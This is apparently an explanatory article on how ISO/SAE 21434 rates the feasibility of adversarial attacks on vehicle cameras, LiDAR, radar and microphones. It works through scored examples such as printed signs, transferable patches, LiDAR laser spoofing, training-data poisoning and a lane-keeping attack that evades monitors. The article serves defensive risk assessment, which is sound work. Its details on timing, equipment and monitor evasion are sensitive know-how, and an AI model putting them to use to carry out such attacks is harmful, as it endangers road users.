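# How feasible adversarial attacks on vehicle perception are: ratings for cameras, LiDAR, radar and acoustic sensors

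## Vehicle sensors, attacks on them, and what feasibility means

Vehicles with driver assistance or automated driving sense the road around them with cameras, LiDAR (ranging by laser), radar, ultrasonic sensors and, in some models, microphones. Perception is the part of the driving system that uses the sensor data to identify objects, lanes and signs and to estimate distances. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a scene, a signal or data that makes perception give a wrong output. Researchers have demonstrated attacks on all of these sensors, and no manufacturer can guard against every attack equally well. Security analysts therefore rate the feasibility of each attack, from very low to high, according to how easily someone could carry it out. This rating helps determine which defences the manufacturer must build.

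Andy Weedman found that his Tesla Model 3, driving on Autopilot, repeatedly braked hard on the same stretch of road. The cause was a stop sign printed on a billboard, according to Futurism's *Tesla Keeps “Slamming on the Brakes” When It Sees Stop Sign*. The effect was unintentional, but an attacker who wanted to reproduce it would need a large print and a place to hang it.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) used a laser instead in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. Their roadside rig finds the LiDAR on an approaching car from 110 metres away, tracks it while the car travels at 60 km/h and fires infrared pulses into it. In driving tests this added at least 1,000 false points to the LiDAR's data, and a car may brake for a phantom obstacle made of such points. The parts cost $2,300. Laboratory instruments and a laptop cost another $11,400, though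 the team thinks a device for a few hundred dollars could replace the most expensive instrument. An aiming error of one degree moves the beam about 1.7 metres at a distance of 100 metres, so they chose a motor with a resolution of 0.088 degrees, or about 15 centimetres at that range. The printed sign needs no such equipment or aiming, and it keeps working unattended.

### What the sensors measure

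A camera records the brightness and colour of the light that reaches it. A neural network draws boxes around the objects in the image and gives each box a label and a confidence score, as Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) explain in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", a kind of structured review). The image does not record distance, so software has to infer it from cues in a single picture or, with a stereo camera, from the small offset between the pictures behind two lenses. Cameras are the main sensor for anything identified by paint or colour, such as the number on a speed-limit sign, a lane marking or the state of a traffic light.

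LiDAR, radar and ultrasonic sensors send out a signal and measure the echo. If the signal travels at speed *v* and the echo returns after time *t*, the distance *d* to the object is

*d* = *vt* / 2

with the division by two because the signal covers the distance twice.

LiDAR does this with infrared laser pulses. It fires them at many angles and combines the echoes into a point cloud, a three-dimensional set of dots that traces the surfaces around the car.

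Automotive radar uses radio waves and usually measures *t* indirectly. It transmits a chirp, a wave whose frequency rises steadily, and mixes the returning echo with the wave it is transmitting at that moment. The echo left earlier, so its frequency is lower. If the frequency rises at a rate *S*, the difference is *f* = *St*, and the distance is *d* = *vf* / 2*S*. Radar also uses the Doppler shift to measure how fast an object is approaching or receding. It works well in fog and rain, but it resolves shapes more coarsely than a camera or LiDAR does.

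Ultrasonic sensors, used mostly for parking, send short bursts of sound too high for humans to hear and cover the few metres around the car. An exterior microphone measures changes in air pressure without emitting any sound. Software can use these measurements to recognise a siren and, with several microphones, estimate its direction from the order in which the sound reaches them.

### What the echo formula asks of an attacker

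Sound and light differ so much in speed that the same timing error has absurdly different effects.

| | Ultrasonic sensor | LiDAR and radar |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the signal | about 343 m/s | about 300,000 km/s |
| Shift in the reading from a timing error of 1 ms | about 17 cm | about 150 km |
| Delay that shifts the reading by 1 m | about 5.8 ms | about 6.7 ns |

To move a parking sensor's reading by half a metre, an attacker needs timing accurate to milliseconds, which ordinary audio electronics handle easily. To place a phantom car in LiDAR data with the same accuracy, the attacker must time the pulse to within about three nanoseconds (billionths of a second). A pulse that is a millisecond late falls far outside the period in which the LiDAR accepts echoes. A false radar echo needs similar precision because it must start in step with the radar's chirp and rise in frequency at the same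 rate.

An attacker who records a LiDAR pulse and sends it back can only make the echo arrive later, so the phantom object appears farther from the car than the attacker's device. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) notes this limitation in an early replay experiment. To place a phantom nearer than the device, the attacker must predict when the genuine pulse will arrive and fire before it does. Many recent LiDARs vary their firing times at random, which prevents this prediction. Hiding an object takes less precision because, as Sato and colleagues explain, an attacker can flood the LiDAR with rapid pulses and overwrite the true echoes without any synchronisation.

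An attacker does not have to imitate an echo to fool a camera. The effect may still have to appear while the car is in the right place, but a picture on a wall meets this requirement because it does not move.

### From the sensor to the brakes

Perception passes its list of objects to planning, which predicts how they will move and chooses a path. Control then turns the path into steering, acceleration and braking. Khan and colleagues stress that each stage relies on the output of the one before, so a sensor error can affect how the vehicle brakes.

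A false detection can also disappear before it affects the car's driving. Driving software tracks objects from one frame to the next and smooths out brief mistakes, so a false object usually has to last for several frames. It also has to be close to the car's path before the planner will order hard braking. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in a review of 121 papers that is also titled *SoK*, consider a ghost car injected into LiDAR data. A ghost directly ahead would force an emergency stop, but attackers still struggle to fake an object within 5 metres of a modern LiDAR, because a near object returns a dense cloud of points. The reviewers think an indirect attack is more practical. The attacker creates a moving ghost at medium range, the prediction software extends its motion into a collision course, and the planner brakes for the predicted crash. Sensor fusion, which combines data from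 several sensors, may suppress the ghost before it affects prediction or planning.

Some attacks need very little time. In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) showed stereo cameras simple repeating patterns that disrupted the matching of the two images. Half a second of exposure triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. A car travelling at 40 km/h, the highest speed they tested in simulation, covers about five and a half metres in that time.

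### Routes and goals

Attackers can reach perception through the road scene, through the sensor's own physical channel, or through the vehicle itself.

Environment modification means placing, painting or altering physical objects in the road scene. The best-known tool is the patch, a printed pattern computed to mislead a model and attached to an object. Many cruder methods also work. Waymo robotaxis stopped for a man in Arizona who wore a T-shirt with a stop sign on it (OECD incident monitor, *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona*, 2024). LiDAR is also vulnerable. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes mirrors that reflect LiDAR pulses so that an obstacle appears where there is none. With the mirrors at a shallow 30-degree angle, the phantom obstacle appeared only when the car was a few metres away, and the car stopped with a violent jerk.

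Signal injection means directing light, radio waves or sound at a sensor without altering objects in the scene. It includes spoofing, which makes a sensor report something false, and jamming, which overwhelms the sensor with interference so that it reports little or nothing useful. The signal can be of a kind the sensor was not built to detect. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists lasers aimed at microphones, and sound and electromagnetic interference aimed at cameras.

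Attacks that require access to the vehicle or its data range from software intrusion to physical tampering. Curran and colleagues cite malicious firmware that rewrote sensor data in real time and caused emergency braking or collisions in Apollo 7.0, Baidu's open-source driving software. *Attacker model for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Monteuuis, Petit and colleagues, 2018) includes a mechanic who swaps a component and an attacker who turns a sensor to a new angle. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) reports that researchers in Munich shifted what a LiDAR or camera records just by sticking tape over it.

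The first two routes overlap slightly. A projector that casts a false image onto a road sign sends light, but the light reaches the sensor by way of an object in the scene. Curran and colleagues group it with altered pavement and other changes to the environment, while Khan and colleagues treat projection as a different medium from a sticker. Analysts have to classify such attacks case by case, and the choice matters because changing the road environment has both drawbacks and advantages for the attacker. The attacker needs time at the site, risks being noticed and leaves evidence that a road crew can remove, but the object works unattended on every susceptible car that passes. Khan and colleagues regard physical-world attacks as more accessible and scalable, partly for this reason and partly because the signal attacks in their sample tend to require specialised knowledge and equipment.

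Whatever the route, most attackers pursue one of three goals:

- Hiding an object, so that the car does not brake or give way.
- Creating an object, so that the car brakes or swerves for nothing.
- Misclassifying an object, so that the car applies the wrong rule, for instance by reading one speed limit as another.

Signs can be attacked in all three ways. UC Irvine (2025) announced tests on top-selling consumer cars in which some attacks made real signs undetectable and others made the cars detect signs that did not exist. Possible results include unintended emergency braking and speeding. Some attacks only shift an object's apparent position, and their effect depends on the direction. Bhupathiraju and colleagues could make a commercial stereo camera place an obstacle up to 20 metres too far away or up to 12 metres too near. For a car about to brake, the first error is close to hiding the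 obstacle, while the second may cause the same stop as a phantom object.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows all of the target system's internals, including its neural network's architecture and learned parameters. A grey-box attacker knows some of them, perhaps the architecture but not the parameters. A black-box attacker knows none of them, and either works from inputs and outputs that anyone can observe or develops the attack on another model in the hope that it will also work on the target.

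These labels mean little unless the analyst also says what the knowledge is about. For an attacker who injects a phantom object into LiDAR data, knowing the neural network may matter less than knowing the LiDAR's scan pattern and where it is pointing at that moment. Sato and colleagues class knowledge of the pattern and direction as white-box. One of their own object-hiding attacks, which they class as grey-box, needs only a rough idea of when the LiDAR sweeps across the target, and the attack rig gets this from a light sensor. Flooding the LiDAR with pulses is black-box. The LiDAR model is rarely secret, and *SLAMSpoof* (2025) assumes that an attacker can learn it from the sensor's appearance or from documents.

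Khan and colleagues conclude from their 48 studies that black-box attacks mostly target cameras and that attacks on LiDAR and radar rely on white-box assumptions. This may be true of the average paper, but it is too strong as a rule for rating attacks. The LiDAR flooding just mentioned is one exception. Active sensors also transmit much of what an attacker needs to know. Zhang and colleagues describe black-box radar attackers who receive the victim's transmissions, estimate the period and slope of the chirps, and predict the next ones.

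### Feasibility, applicability, success, impact and risk

The feasibility of an attack depends on the time, skill, knowledge, equipment and window of opportunity (access, time and closeness to the target) it requires. The automotive cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 turns these factors into a rating. Applicability, one ingredient of feasibility, is how well the attack works under real, uncontrolled conditions. It can differ between two cars from the same maker. PetaPixel's *YouTuber Tests Whether Tesla Cybertruck is Fooled by Giant Photo* (2025) describes a test in which a 2022 Tesla Model Y failed to detect a wall printed with a picture of the road ahead, and the driver had to brake. A 2025 Cybertruck stopped by itself.

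A success rate is a narrower measure, the share of attempts or video frames in which an attack did what the experimenters wanted in their set-up. Curran and colleagues complain that the definition of success varies between papers, with one team counting any wrong label and another counting only evasion of a popular defence. Impact is the harm that follows if the attack works, and a success rate may be a very poor guide to it. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Poster*, found that existing studies of physical objects that evade detection had measured only the effect on the AI component, not the effect on the whole driving system. Risk combines feasibility with impact. Analysts express it as a value from 1 to 5 in a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), the procedure that ISO/SAE 21434 sets out.

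An experiment with a lottery advertisement shows how these can differ. Nassi, Shams and colleagues (2022), in *bAdvertisement*, changed one of the winning numbers from 35 to 30, printed the advertisement and stuck it on the back of a car. A second car followed it through a closed parking lot, carrying a Mobileye 630 PRO, a driver-assistance unit that owners can add to their windscreen. The unit reported a 30 km/h speed limit. In another run it reported a limit of 50, from a number that was already in the original advertisement.

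The attack succeeded, but its impact on that car was close to nil because the 630 PRO only shows a notice to the driver. In a car that adjusts its own speed to the signs it detects, the same sheet of paper could do real harm. Applicability remains open, since conditions in a parking lot with a well-placed advertisement differ greatly from those on a wet motorway. Feasibility depends on how the attacker gets the picture onto the road. Printing it and putting it up in person takes almost no skill but requires a visit to the scene. Nassi and colleagues instead considered an attacker who breaks into a printing house's computer and alters the file before it goes to press. That takes more expertise but no presence on the road, so an analyst would have to rate the two paths separately.

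The laser rig's feasibility is lowered by the equipment and skill it requires. However, its success rate in hiding objects from a car travelling at 60 km/h was at least 96 per cent, up to the braking distance of 20 metres, and the attack could cause a collision at full speed. When Sato and colleagues let driving software control a real vehicle under this attack, the vehicle crashed into a mock parked car. They ran that test at 5 km/h, at night and on a private road, to protect people and the facilities.

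## How the automotive cybersecurity standard rates attacker effort

An attack using a lottery advertisement and one using a roadside laser rig take very different effort, and a manufacturer needs a common scale to compare them. ISO/SAE 21434 has provided one, with four levels of feasibility, since August 2021. Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023) note in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* that the standard specifies what analysts must do but not how, so analysts can choose their own method for rating feasibility. Annex G gives three example methods, and the same attack can be rated at opposite ends of the scale depending on which one they use.

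### From vehicle function to attack path

A TARA begins with an item, which is a function of the vehicle together with the components that carry it out. Suppose the item is automatic emergency braking with a camera. Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Assessment Graphs*, lay out the sequence of steps, which for this item would run roughly as follows:

1. The analysts identify assets and the properties that need protection. One asset is the list of objects that perception passes to planning, and one property is its integrity, meaning that nobody has tampered with it. They also describe the damage that could follow, for instance that the car brakes hard on a clear motorway and a lorry runs into it.
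2. They identify threat scenarios, the possible causes of that damage. Here, a stop sign that does not exist gets onto the list.
3. They rate the impact on road users as negligible, moderate, major or severe, looking at safety, money, the working of the vehicle and privacy.
4. They look for attack paths, the sequences of actions that could bring the threat scenario about. Someone might hang up a printed sign, alter an advertisement before it goes to press, or break into the car's software and edit the list directly.
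5. They rate the feasibility of each path.

The remaining steps turn feasibility and impact into a risk value and a decision on what to do about it.

Feasibility is the harder of the two ratings to get right. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) attributes this to the technical details of each product. A poster that fools one camera may have no effect on another, although the lorry does the same damage whichever camera caused the braking.

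If several attack paths lead to the same threat scenario, the scenario normally takes the highest feasibility rating among them, which is the rating of the easiest path. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, make this reasoning precise with a relation they call dominance. One path dominates another if it can cause all the same damage and requires no more time, skill, knowledge, access or equipment. As long as the dominant path exists, the other cannot raise the risk. A poster that makes a car brake for no reason will usually dominate a laser that does the same, but not a laser that hides a parked car, because the damage is different. If the manufacturer changes the software to ignore signs on billboards, the laser may become the easiest remaining way to cause false braking, and the analysts have to reassess it.

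### The attack-potential method

The most detailed of the three methods adds up points for five factors. It comes from ISO/IEC 18045, a standard for evaluating the security of IT products. More points mean more attacker effort and therefore lower feasibility.

| Factor | Levels (points) |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 day (0), up to 1 week (1), up to 1 month (4), up to 6 months (17), more than 6 months (19) |
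| Specialist expertise | layman (0), proficient (3), expert (6), multiple experts (8) |
| Knowledge of the item | public (0), restricted (3), confidential (7), strictly confidential (11) |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited (0), easy (1), moderate (4), difficult (10) |
| Equipment | standard (0), specialised (4), bespoke (7), multiple bespoke (9) |

An attack path's feasibility is high if its total is 13 or less, medium from 14 to 19, low from 20 to 24, and very low at 25 or more.

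Elapsed time covers finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. For the other factors, Abouelnaga and Jakobs list the definitions from EVITA, an earlier European research project with a very similar scale. Restricted information is shared between organisations, such as a carmaker and its suppliers. Information at the next level stays inside one organisation, and information at the top level stays among a few people. Specialised equipment is equipment the attacker doesn't have but can get without much trouble, whereas bespoke equipment has to be custom-made. The window of opportunity depends on how long the attacker needs access and how many targets they have to reach. EVITA rates it as easy if a day of access and ten targets are enough, and as moderate up to a month and a hundred targets.

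The points for elapsed time jump from 4 to 17 once an attack takes more than a month, so a five-week project can never rate above medium feasibility, even if a layman could do it with household tools. EVITA gives only 10 points for the same level. The high band is also much wider than the medium and low bands. EVITA splits it at 10 points, which separates trivial attacks from those that take some work, but Annex G gives both the same rating.

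Analysts differ in how they rate attack paths with several steps. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020), which predates the final version of the standard, rates each factor by its most demanding step. If one step needs an expert and another only a proficient attacker, the whole path needs an expert. Its example has three steps, which take an expert 14 days, an expert 7 days and a proficient attacker one day. All three need only standard equipment and unlimited access, and the last two require restricted information. With Annex G's points, this path scores 13, which is barely within the range for high feasibility. Unger and colleagues instead add the points of all the steps, which would give the example a score of 26, or very low feasibility. If each factor is capped at its maximum points, the total is 19, or medium.

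Rating skill, knowledge and equipment by the most demanding step of an attack seems more realistic, because an attacker who has found an expert for one step does not need to find another for the next. Time, however, adds up across the steps. For attacks on perception, the laboratory work usually determines the ratings for time, expertise and equipment, and the roadside work determines the rating for window of opportunity.

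### Three attacks worked through

The levels below are illustrative, and another analyst could defend different ones.

| Attack | Elapsed time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed roadside picture | up to 1 week (1) | layman (0) | public (0) | easy (1) | standard (0) | 2 | High |
| Patch optimised against one production model | up to 6 months (17) | expert (6) | confidential (7) | easy (1) | standard (0) | 31 | Very low |
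| Patch that transfers from a public model | up to 1 month (4) | expert (6) | public (0) | easy (1) | standard (0) | 11 | High |
| Laser spoofing of a moving car's LiDAR, first attacker | up to 6 months (17) | expert (6) | public (0) | difficult (10) | bespoke (7) | 40 | Very low |
| The same, by a follower in an easier position | up to 1 month (4) | expert (6) | public (0) | moderate (4) | bespoke (7) | 21 | Low |

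The printed picture could be a stop sign on a billboard or an advertisement containing a suitable number. The attack takes a few days, an ordinary printer and a short visit to the site. If the analyst decided that finding a suitable place was difficult, the total would rise to 11, but the feasibility rating would still be high.

The patch's effort rating depends on which neural network the attacker can use to compute it. Optimising the patch against a production car requires the network inside that car, which the manufacturer keeps confidential. Extracting it and then computing a print that still works as distance and light change could take an expert months. If a patch computed on a model anyone can download also works on the car, the attacker no longer needs confidential knowledge, which removes 7 points, and the shorter development time removes another 13.

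The feasibility rating is therefore high or very low depending on whether patches transfer, which only an experiment can settle. An analyst who gives the patch 31 points because the car's network is secret is assuming that they don't. Time matters almost as much. If the transferable patch took the expert six weeks, it would score 24 and its feasibility would be low.

For the laser, the first attacker has to design a tracking rig, as Sato and colleagues did. Knowledge counts as public because the LiDAR model is rarely secret. The window of opportunity is rated difficult because the attacker needs a clear line of sight to a particular car for the few seconds it takes to pass. A later attacker can work from the published method in less than a month, which alone would reduce the total from 40 to 27, but feasibility would still be rated very low. An easier position, perhaps beside a long straight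 road with slow traffic, would take off another six points and raise the rating to low.

The equipment score could also change the rating. Sato and colleagues built their rig mostly from parts on sale, so an analyst may be unsure whether to rate it as specialised or bespoke. If someone sold the rig ready-made, specialised would be the natural choice, and the follower's total would then be 18, which is medium feasibility.

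Elapsed time contributes heavily to these scores, but HEAVENS, another common automotive method, treats it as secondary and leaves it out. HEAVENS gives each of the other four factors between 0 and 3 points. Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting (2025), in *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, compared the two schemes over all 256 combinations of the four shared factors. The ratings agreed in 189 combinations and differed by one level in the other 67.

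This comparison is less reassuring than it looks because Röttgermann and colleagues set elapsed time to half the sum of the other factors' points. That excludes attacks that take long for other reasons, such as the patch for a production model. Under HEAVENS, the patch gets 2 points for expertise, 2 for confidential knowledge and 1 for the window of opportunity. The total of 5 corresponds to medium feasibility, two levels above the result with Annex G's points and a development time of several months.

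### When the attacker alters the road

None of the five factors directly covers environment modification, which affects the rating mainly through the window of opportunity. Security analysts usually read that factor as access to the vehicle, but someone who puts a picture beside the road only needs access to a wall or a sign. That attacker can choose when to put the picture up and can be far away when the car arrives. A laser operator has to be there when the car is, or at least leave a working rig in place.

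This explains why the window is easy for the picture and the patches in the table and difficult for the first laser attack. The nine-point gap between easy and difficult is wider than either the medium or the low band. An attack that scores 13 with an easy window is rated as highly feasible, but with a difficult window it scores 22 and its feasibility is rated low.

How an analyst reads the factor therefore matters a great deal for some attacks. The transferable patch has 10 points before the window comes in:

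| Reading of the window of opportunity | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited: anyone can walk up to a sign on a public road at any hour | 10 | High |
| Easy: the attacker needs a few unobserved minutes | 11 | High |
| Moderate: the patch has to go somewhere exposed and stay there for days | 14 | Medium |
| Difficult: the patch has to reach one person's car on an unknown route, or hang above a busy motorway | 20 | Low |

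Each reading fits some type of attacker. An object that works on every car makes the task easy for a vandal who doesn't care which car is affected, but it is much less useful to an attacker targeting one driver. Analysts can justify any of the three ratings unless the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) specifies which attacker it covers.

The number of cars that pass the object should not affect the points either. EVITA's definition of the window includes the number of targets an attacker must reach for the attack to succeed, and a sign is one target however many cars pass it. EVITA does rate damage as more severe when it affects several vehicles, so an analyst could count the number of cars a roadside object affects under impact. Breier and Hou advise counting each consideration only once when rating chip attacks, and their advice applies here too. An analyst who has already chosen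 an unlimited window because the object affects every passing car should not also raise the impact for that reason.

Modifying the environment leaves evidence, and the modification is easy to remove, but Annex G has no factor for the risk of getting caught or for how long an attack keeps working. An analyst can account for removal indirectly by arguing that a short-lived object needs better timing and so has a narrower window of opportunity.

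A German railway standard, DIN VDE V 0831-104, explicitly lowers the feasibility rating when the attacker has to be on site, because of the risk of discovery. As Unger and colleagues describe it, analysts look up a preliminary rating from 1 to 5 according to the attacker's resources and knowledge, then subtract 1 if the attack requires presence on site. A break-in at a computer centre that needs few resources and little knowledge drops from 4 to 3. A roadside poster and the laser would also each lose a point, and the rule doesn't distinguish between a five-minute visit and hours of waiting at the kerb.

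### The CVSS formula and the attack vector

Annex G's second method borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which IT security teams use to grade software weaknesses. It multiplies four numbers:

*E* = 8.22 · *V* · *C* · *P* · *U*

Bergler (2023) reproduces the definitions and ranges from the annex. *V*, the attack vector, is the kind of access the attacker needs and ranges from 0.2 to 0.85. *C* is the complexity of the attack (0.44 to 0.77), *P* the privileges the attacker must already have on the system (0.27 to 0.85), and *U* the need for another person to do something (0.62 to 0.85). For all four, a higher value means an easier attack. An exploitability *E* of 2.96 or more means high feasibility, 2.00 to 2.95 medium, 1.06 to 1.99 low, and up to 1.05 very low.

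The remaining method uses the attack vector alone. According to Abouelnaga and Jakobs, it assigns a higher feasibility to a more remote attacker. The table compares the two methods and shows the highest value of *E* that each vector allows.

| Attack vector | Typical meaning | Highest *E* | Best CVSS-based rating | Rating by vector alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | over the internet | 3.89 | High | High |
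| Adjacent | over a nearby link such as Bluetooth | 2.84 | Medium | Medium |
| Local | from inside the system, for instance through an account | 2.52 | Medium | Low |
| Physical | by handling the component | 0.91 | Very low | Very low |

The principle makes sense for ordinary computers. An attacker on the internet can try a million machines, while one who needs physical access has to visit them one at a time. Environment modification is an exception, because an attacker can alter one place and reach many vehicles as they drive past.

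It is unclear which attack vector applies to a sticker on a road sign. "Adjacent", which gives a medium feasibility rating, seems the better fit because the sticker acts on the car's perception from some metres away, much as a short-range radio signal would. However, that CVSS category was written for attacks over a shared network, not a line of sight. An analyst may instead choose "physical", which gives a very low rating, because the attacker has to handle the sign. But in CVSS, "physical" applies only to attackers who touch the vulnerable component, which here is the car's perception, and this attacker never touches the car.

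The formula's result depends on whether the analyst classes the attack as physical or adjacent. A simple sticker that requires no privileges and no help from anyone has an *E* of 0.91 if classed as physical and 2.84 if classed as adjacent. A complicated patch classed as adjacent has an *E* of 1.62, which is rated low. None of these values reaches the high rating that a simple printed picture receives under the attack-potential method.

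Rating by attack vector gives an even odder result for the lottery advertisement. Nassi and colleagues imagined an attacker who breaks into a printing house's computer. An analyst could call this a network attack and rate its feasibility high. If the attacker instead printed the same picture at home and glued it up by hand, the analyst could rate it very low, even though this takes less skill.

Of the three methods, only the attack-potential method can account for what makes an attack on perception hard. The standard allows all three, but Röttgermann and colleagues expect that they would rarely give identical ratings, and that the vector method would differ most from the others because it considers only distance.

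### Physical paths and published knowledge

Breier and Hou published a detailed criticism of the lowest row of the table above in October 2026. They discuss attacks on a vehicle's chips, such as reading out a control unit through a forgotten debug connector or disturbing a processor with an electromagnetic pulse so that it skips a security check. All of these attacks require physical access. With the physical value of *V* and the other three numbers as favourable to the attacker as possible, *E* is at most 0.91. An attack needs an *E* above 1.05 to leave the very low band, so all attacks of this kind are rated very low.

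An open debug connector that exposes a key shared by a whole fleet therefore gets the same rating as a key inside a tested security chip. Breier and Hou examined ten published attacks on automotive components, dated 2008 to 2025. Both methods would have rated all ten very low, though all had succeeded. In eight, the attacker gained something that reached beyond a single secret, such as a fleet-wide key or control over the check that protects the vehicle's software. Breier and Hou acknowledge that they hand-picked successful attacks, so the ten cases prove that the cap can hide serious attacks, but not how often it does.

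The attack-potential method has no such cap, but Breier and Hou found it very sensitive to two assumptions about the attacker. One is whether somebody has already published the attack. The other is who has access to the component. They scored an electromagnetic attack on the check that a control unit makes when it starts up:

| Attacker | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| First attacker, with unlimited access to a unit | 27 | Very low |
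| Follower who owns the car or has bought a spare unit | 11 | High |
| Follower in a workshop | 15 | Medium |
| Follower who must remove and refit the unit unnoticed | 21 | Low |

The control unit is the same in every row. Likewise, the laser discussed above did not change, but its score fell by 13 points once somebody had published a method.

Smart-card evaluators partly avoid this problem by scoring the work of discovering an attack separately from the work of repeating it on another card. ISO/SAE 21434 has no such split, so Breier and Hou propose rules to use instead. Analysts should assume that the attacker is repeating a method someone else discovered, because vehicles stay on the road for well over a decade and methods spread in that time. They should also assume the widest access held by any attacker who could cause the damage in question, and give no points for resistance that nobody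 has demonstrated. Under these rules, secrecy alone gets no points, and knowledge counts as public unless evidence shows that the attacker needs controlled information and could not get it from a spare unit.

Breier and Hou leave sensor spoofing out of their scheme, saying it needs its own interpretation of feasibility, but their rules can be applied fairly easily to the worked examples. If an attacker could extract the neural network from a spare unit, the production-model patch would lose its 7 points for confidential knowledge and score 24, which is rated low. With a published procedure that cut the work to less than a month, it would score 11. A manufacturer who wanted to keep the very low rating would have to test whether patches from public models work on the car.

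The follower rule probably fits sensors better than neural networks, because a software update may accidentally stop a published adversarial patch from working, whereas a LiDAR normally keeps the same optics and timing for the life of the car. Breier and Hou have not yet measured whether analysts' ratings agree more when they use these rules, and list this as future work.

### Disagreement over access and weights

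Practitioners had complained about the attack-potential method before. After using the standard for a few months at a large parts supplier, Greiner, Massierer and colleagues (2022) reported in *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment* that it does not readily yield realistic and consistent feasibility ratings. According to Breier and Hou's summary, they found that analysts differ most in how they understand the window of opportunity. They propose staying within the standard but using more specific interpretations and modified scales.

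In *WOLVES*, Kamtam, Lu and colleagues (2025) propose replacing expert ratings of the window of opportunity with traffic simulations that estimate how likely an attacker is to get a usable opportunity. They object that the ratings rest on subjective opinion and that there is too little data on past incidents to correct it. According to Breier and Hou, they also think the factor fails to separate remote from physical attacks. The case study has one attacker and one target with a Bluetooth connection, on two stretches of British motorway.

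Simulation would suit the laser rig well. An analyst could calculate how many seconds a car stays within range and in line with the laser at a given speed, and how that varies between stretches of road. Simulation would help less with a poster, where the uncertainties are whether anyone notices it being put up and how soon somebody complains.

Other critics object to the point values themselves. *PSP Framework* (2023) argues that the standard prescribes fixed values, which analysts cannot adjust to vehicle networks and which can mislead them. Strictly speaking the values are not fixed, because those in Annex G are examples and a company may use its own, but the objection has some force in practice. Röttgermann and colleagues, who assess companies against the standard, warn that "it is only a recommendation" is a weak defence, because assessors treat the recommended methods as the state of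 the art. They also doubt that any numerical scheme can stop experts from filling in the same table differently.

### Measuring effort on machine-learning models

Measuring an attacker's effort might avoid the problems of relying on expert judgement. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, tried to do this for attacks on a neural network that recognises road signs. They used poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training images so that the network learns a wrong response. They altered half of the training set for a small network and gave all the altered images the same label, which reduced the network's accuracy from 94 to 6 per cent.

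Schröder and Breier could easily express the damage as a number, but they needed several measurements for the effort: 21 steps that the attacker has to complete, 1,037 seconds of training and attack time, and a computing load of 9 per cent of the processor and about 8 gigabytes of graphics memory. These measurements have no common unit, and Schröder and Breier conclude that no single value can represent the effort and that analysts must interpret each measurement separately. They think comparison will become possible once others have measured many more attacks in the same way.

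Annex G avoids the difficulty by fixing the point values in advance. Increasing the work from one month to six adds 13 points to an attack's score, more than the 11 points for needing strictly confidential knowledge. The annex treats time and knowledge as comparable, but the experiment doesn't support that or any particular weighting of the two.

The measurements also leave out much of what makes such an attack hard. The 1,037 seconds, about 17 minutes, would add no points for elapsed time, but they cover only running an attack that other researchers had spent far longer inventing. The measurements don't cover how an outsider would obtain half of a carmaker's training data. For a patch, too, the computing time doesn't include the weeks of printing and testing on a real road.

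### Information needs and detectability

*Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, November 2026) shows how strongly a rating can depend on what the attacker needs to know. In its simulation of a lane-keeping system at 20 km/h, an attacker on the car's internal network rewrites the message that reports the car's distance from the centre of the lane. By changing this value gently, the attacker gets the controller to steer the car out of its lane while the reported position looks normal.

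One version of the attack used confidential design data, including the equations of the car's motion and the settings of the filter that smooths the sensor readings. The other used no design data and learned to predict normal readings from recorded network traffic. Both pushed the car about 1.25 metres off course, beyond the 0.9 metres between the centre and the edge of the lane, and kept it outside the lane for around nine seconds.

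| Version | Elapsed time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With design data | 4 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 21 | Low |
| From recorded traffic | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 | High |

The knowledge factor accounts for 7 points of the 13-point drop and would alone have brought the total to 14, which is medium. The rest came from ud din and Ahmed's judgement that fitting a standard statistical model takes less time and skill than working with the design data. They assigned all the levels themselves, and their attacker already has a position between the sensor and the controller, for which a moderate window of opportunity seems generous to the attacker. Removing the need for secret information lowers the score under several factors at once, as it does for a patch that transfers from a public model.

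They also ran seven monitoring programs alongside the attack, each set to raise a false alarm 1 per cent of the time. None flagged the attack in more than 2.4 per cent of the samples, whereas at least one monitor flagged cruder attacks, such as random values or a frozen reading, in 66 to 100 per cent. The standard's five factors do not distinguish between the two kinds of attack. Both were easy and equally dangerous, so the standard's calculation gave them the same maximum risk value.

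ud din and Ahmed propose an adjusted risk value:

*R* = 1 + *I* · *F* · (1 − *A*)

*I* and *F* are numerical values for impact and feasibility, and *A* is the alarm rate of the best-performing monitor. Without *A*, the attack from recorded traffic and the frozen reading both have a risk value of 5. Including *A* lowers the first to 4.91 and the second to 2.35.

The correction changes the weight in the right direction, but the alarm rate is a crude measure. The simulation takes a sample every millisecond, so a monitor that flags two thirds of the samples would detect the frozen reading almost immediately, yet the formula still leaves the frozen reading with about a third of its weight. The alarm's value also depends largely on whether the car can respond usefully to it.

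People outside the car, as well as the monitors inside it, can detect some attacks on perception. Drivers and road crews can see a poster and may report it or take it down, but nobody at the roadside can see an infrared laser pulse. Annex G assigns no points for this difference.

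## Studies that score the published attacks

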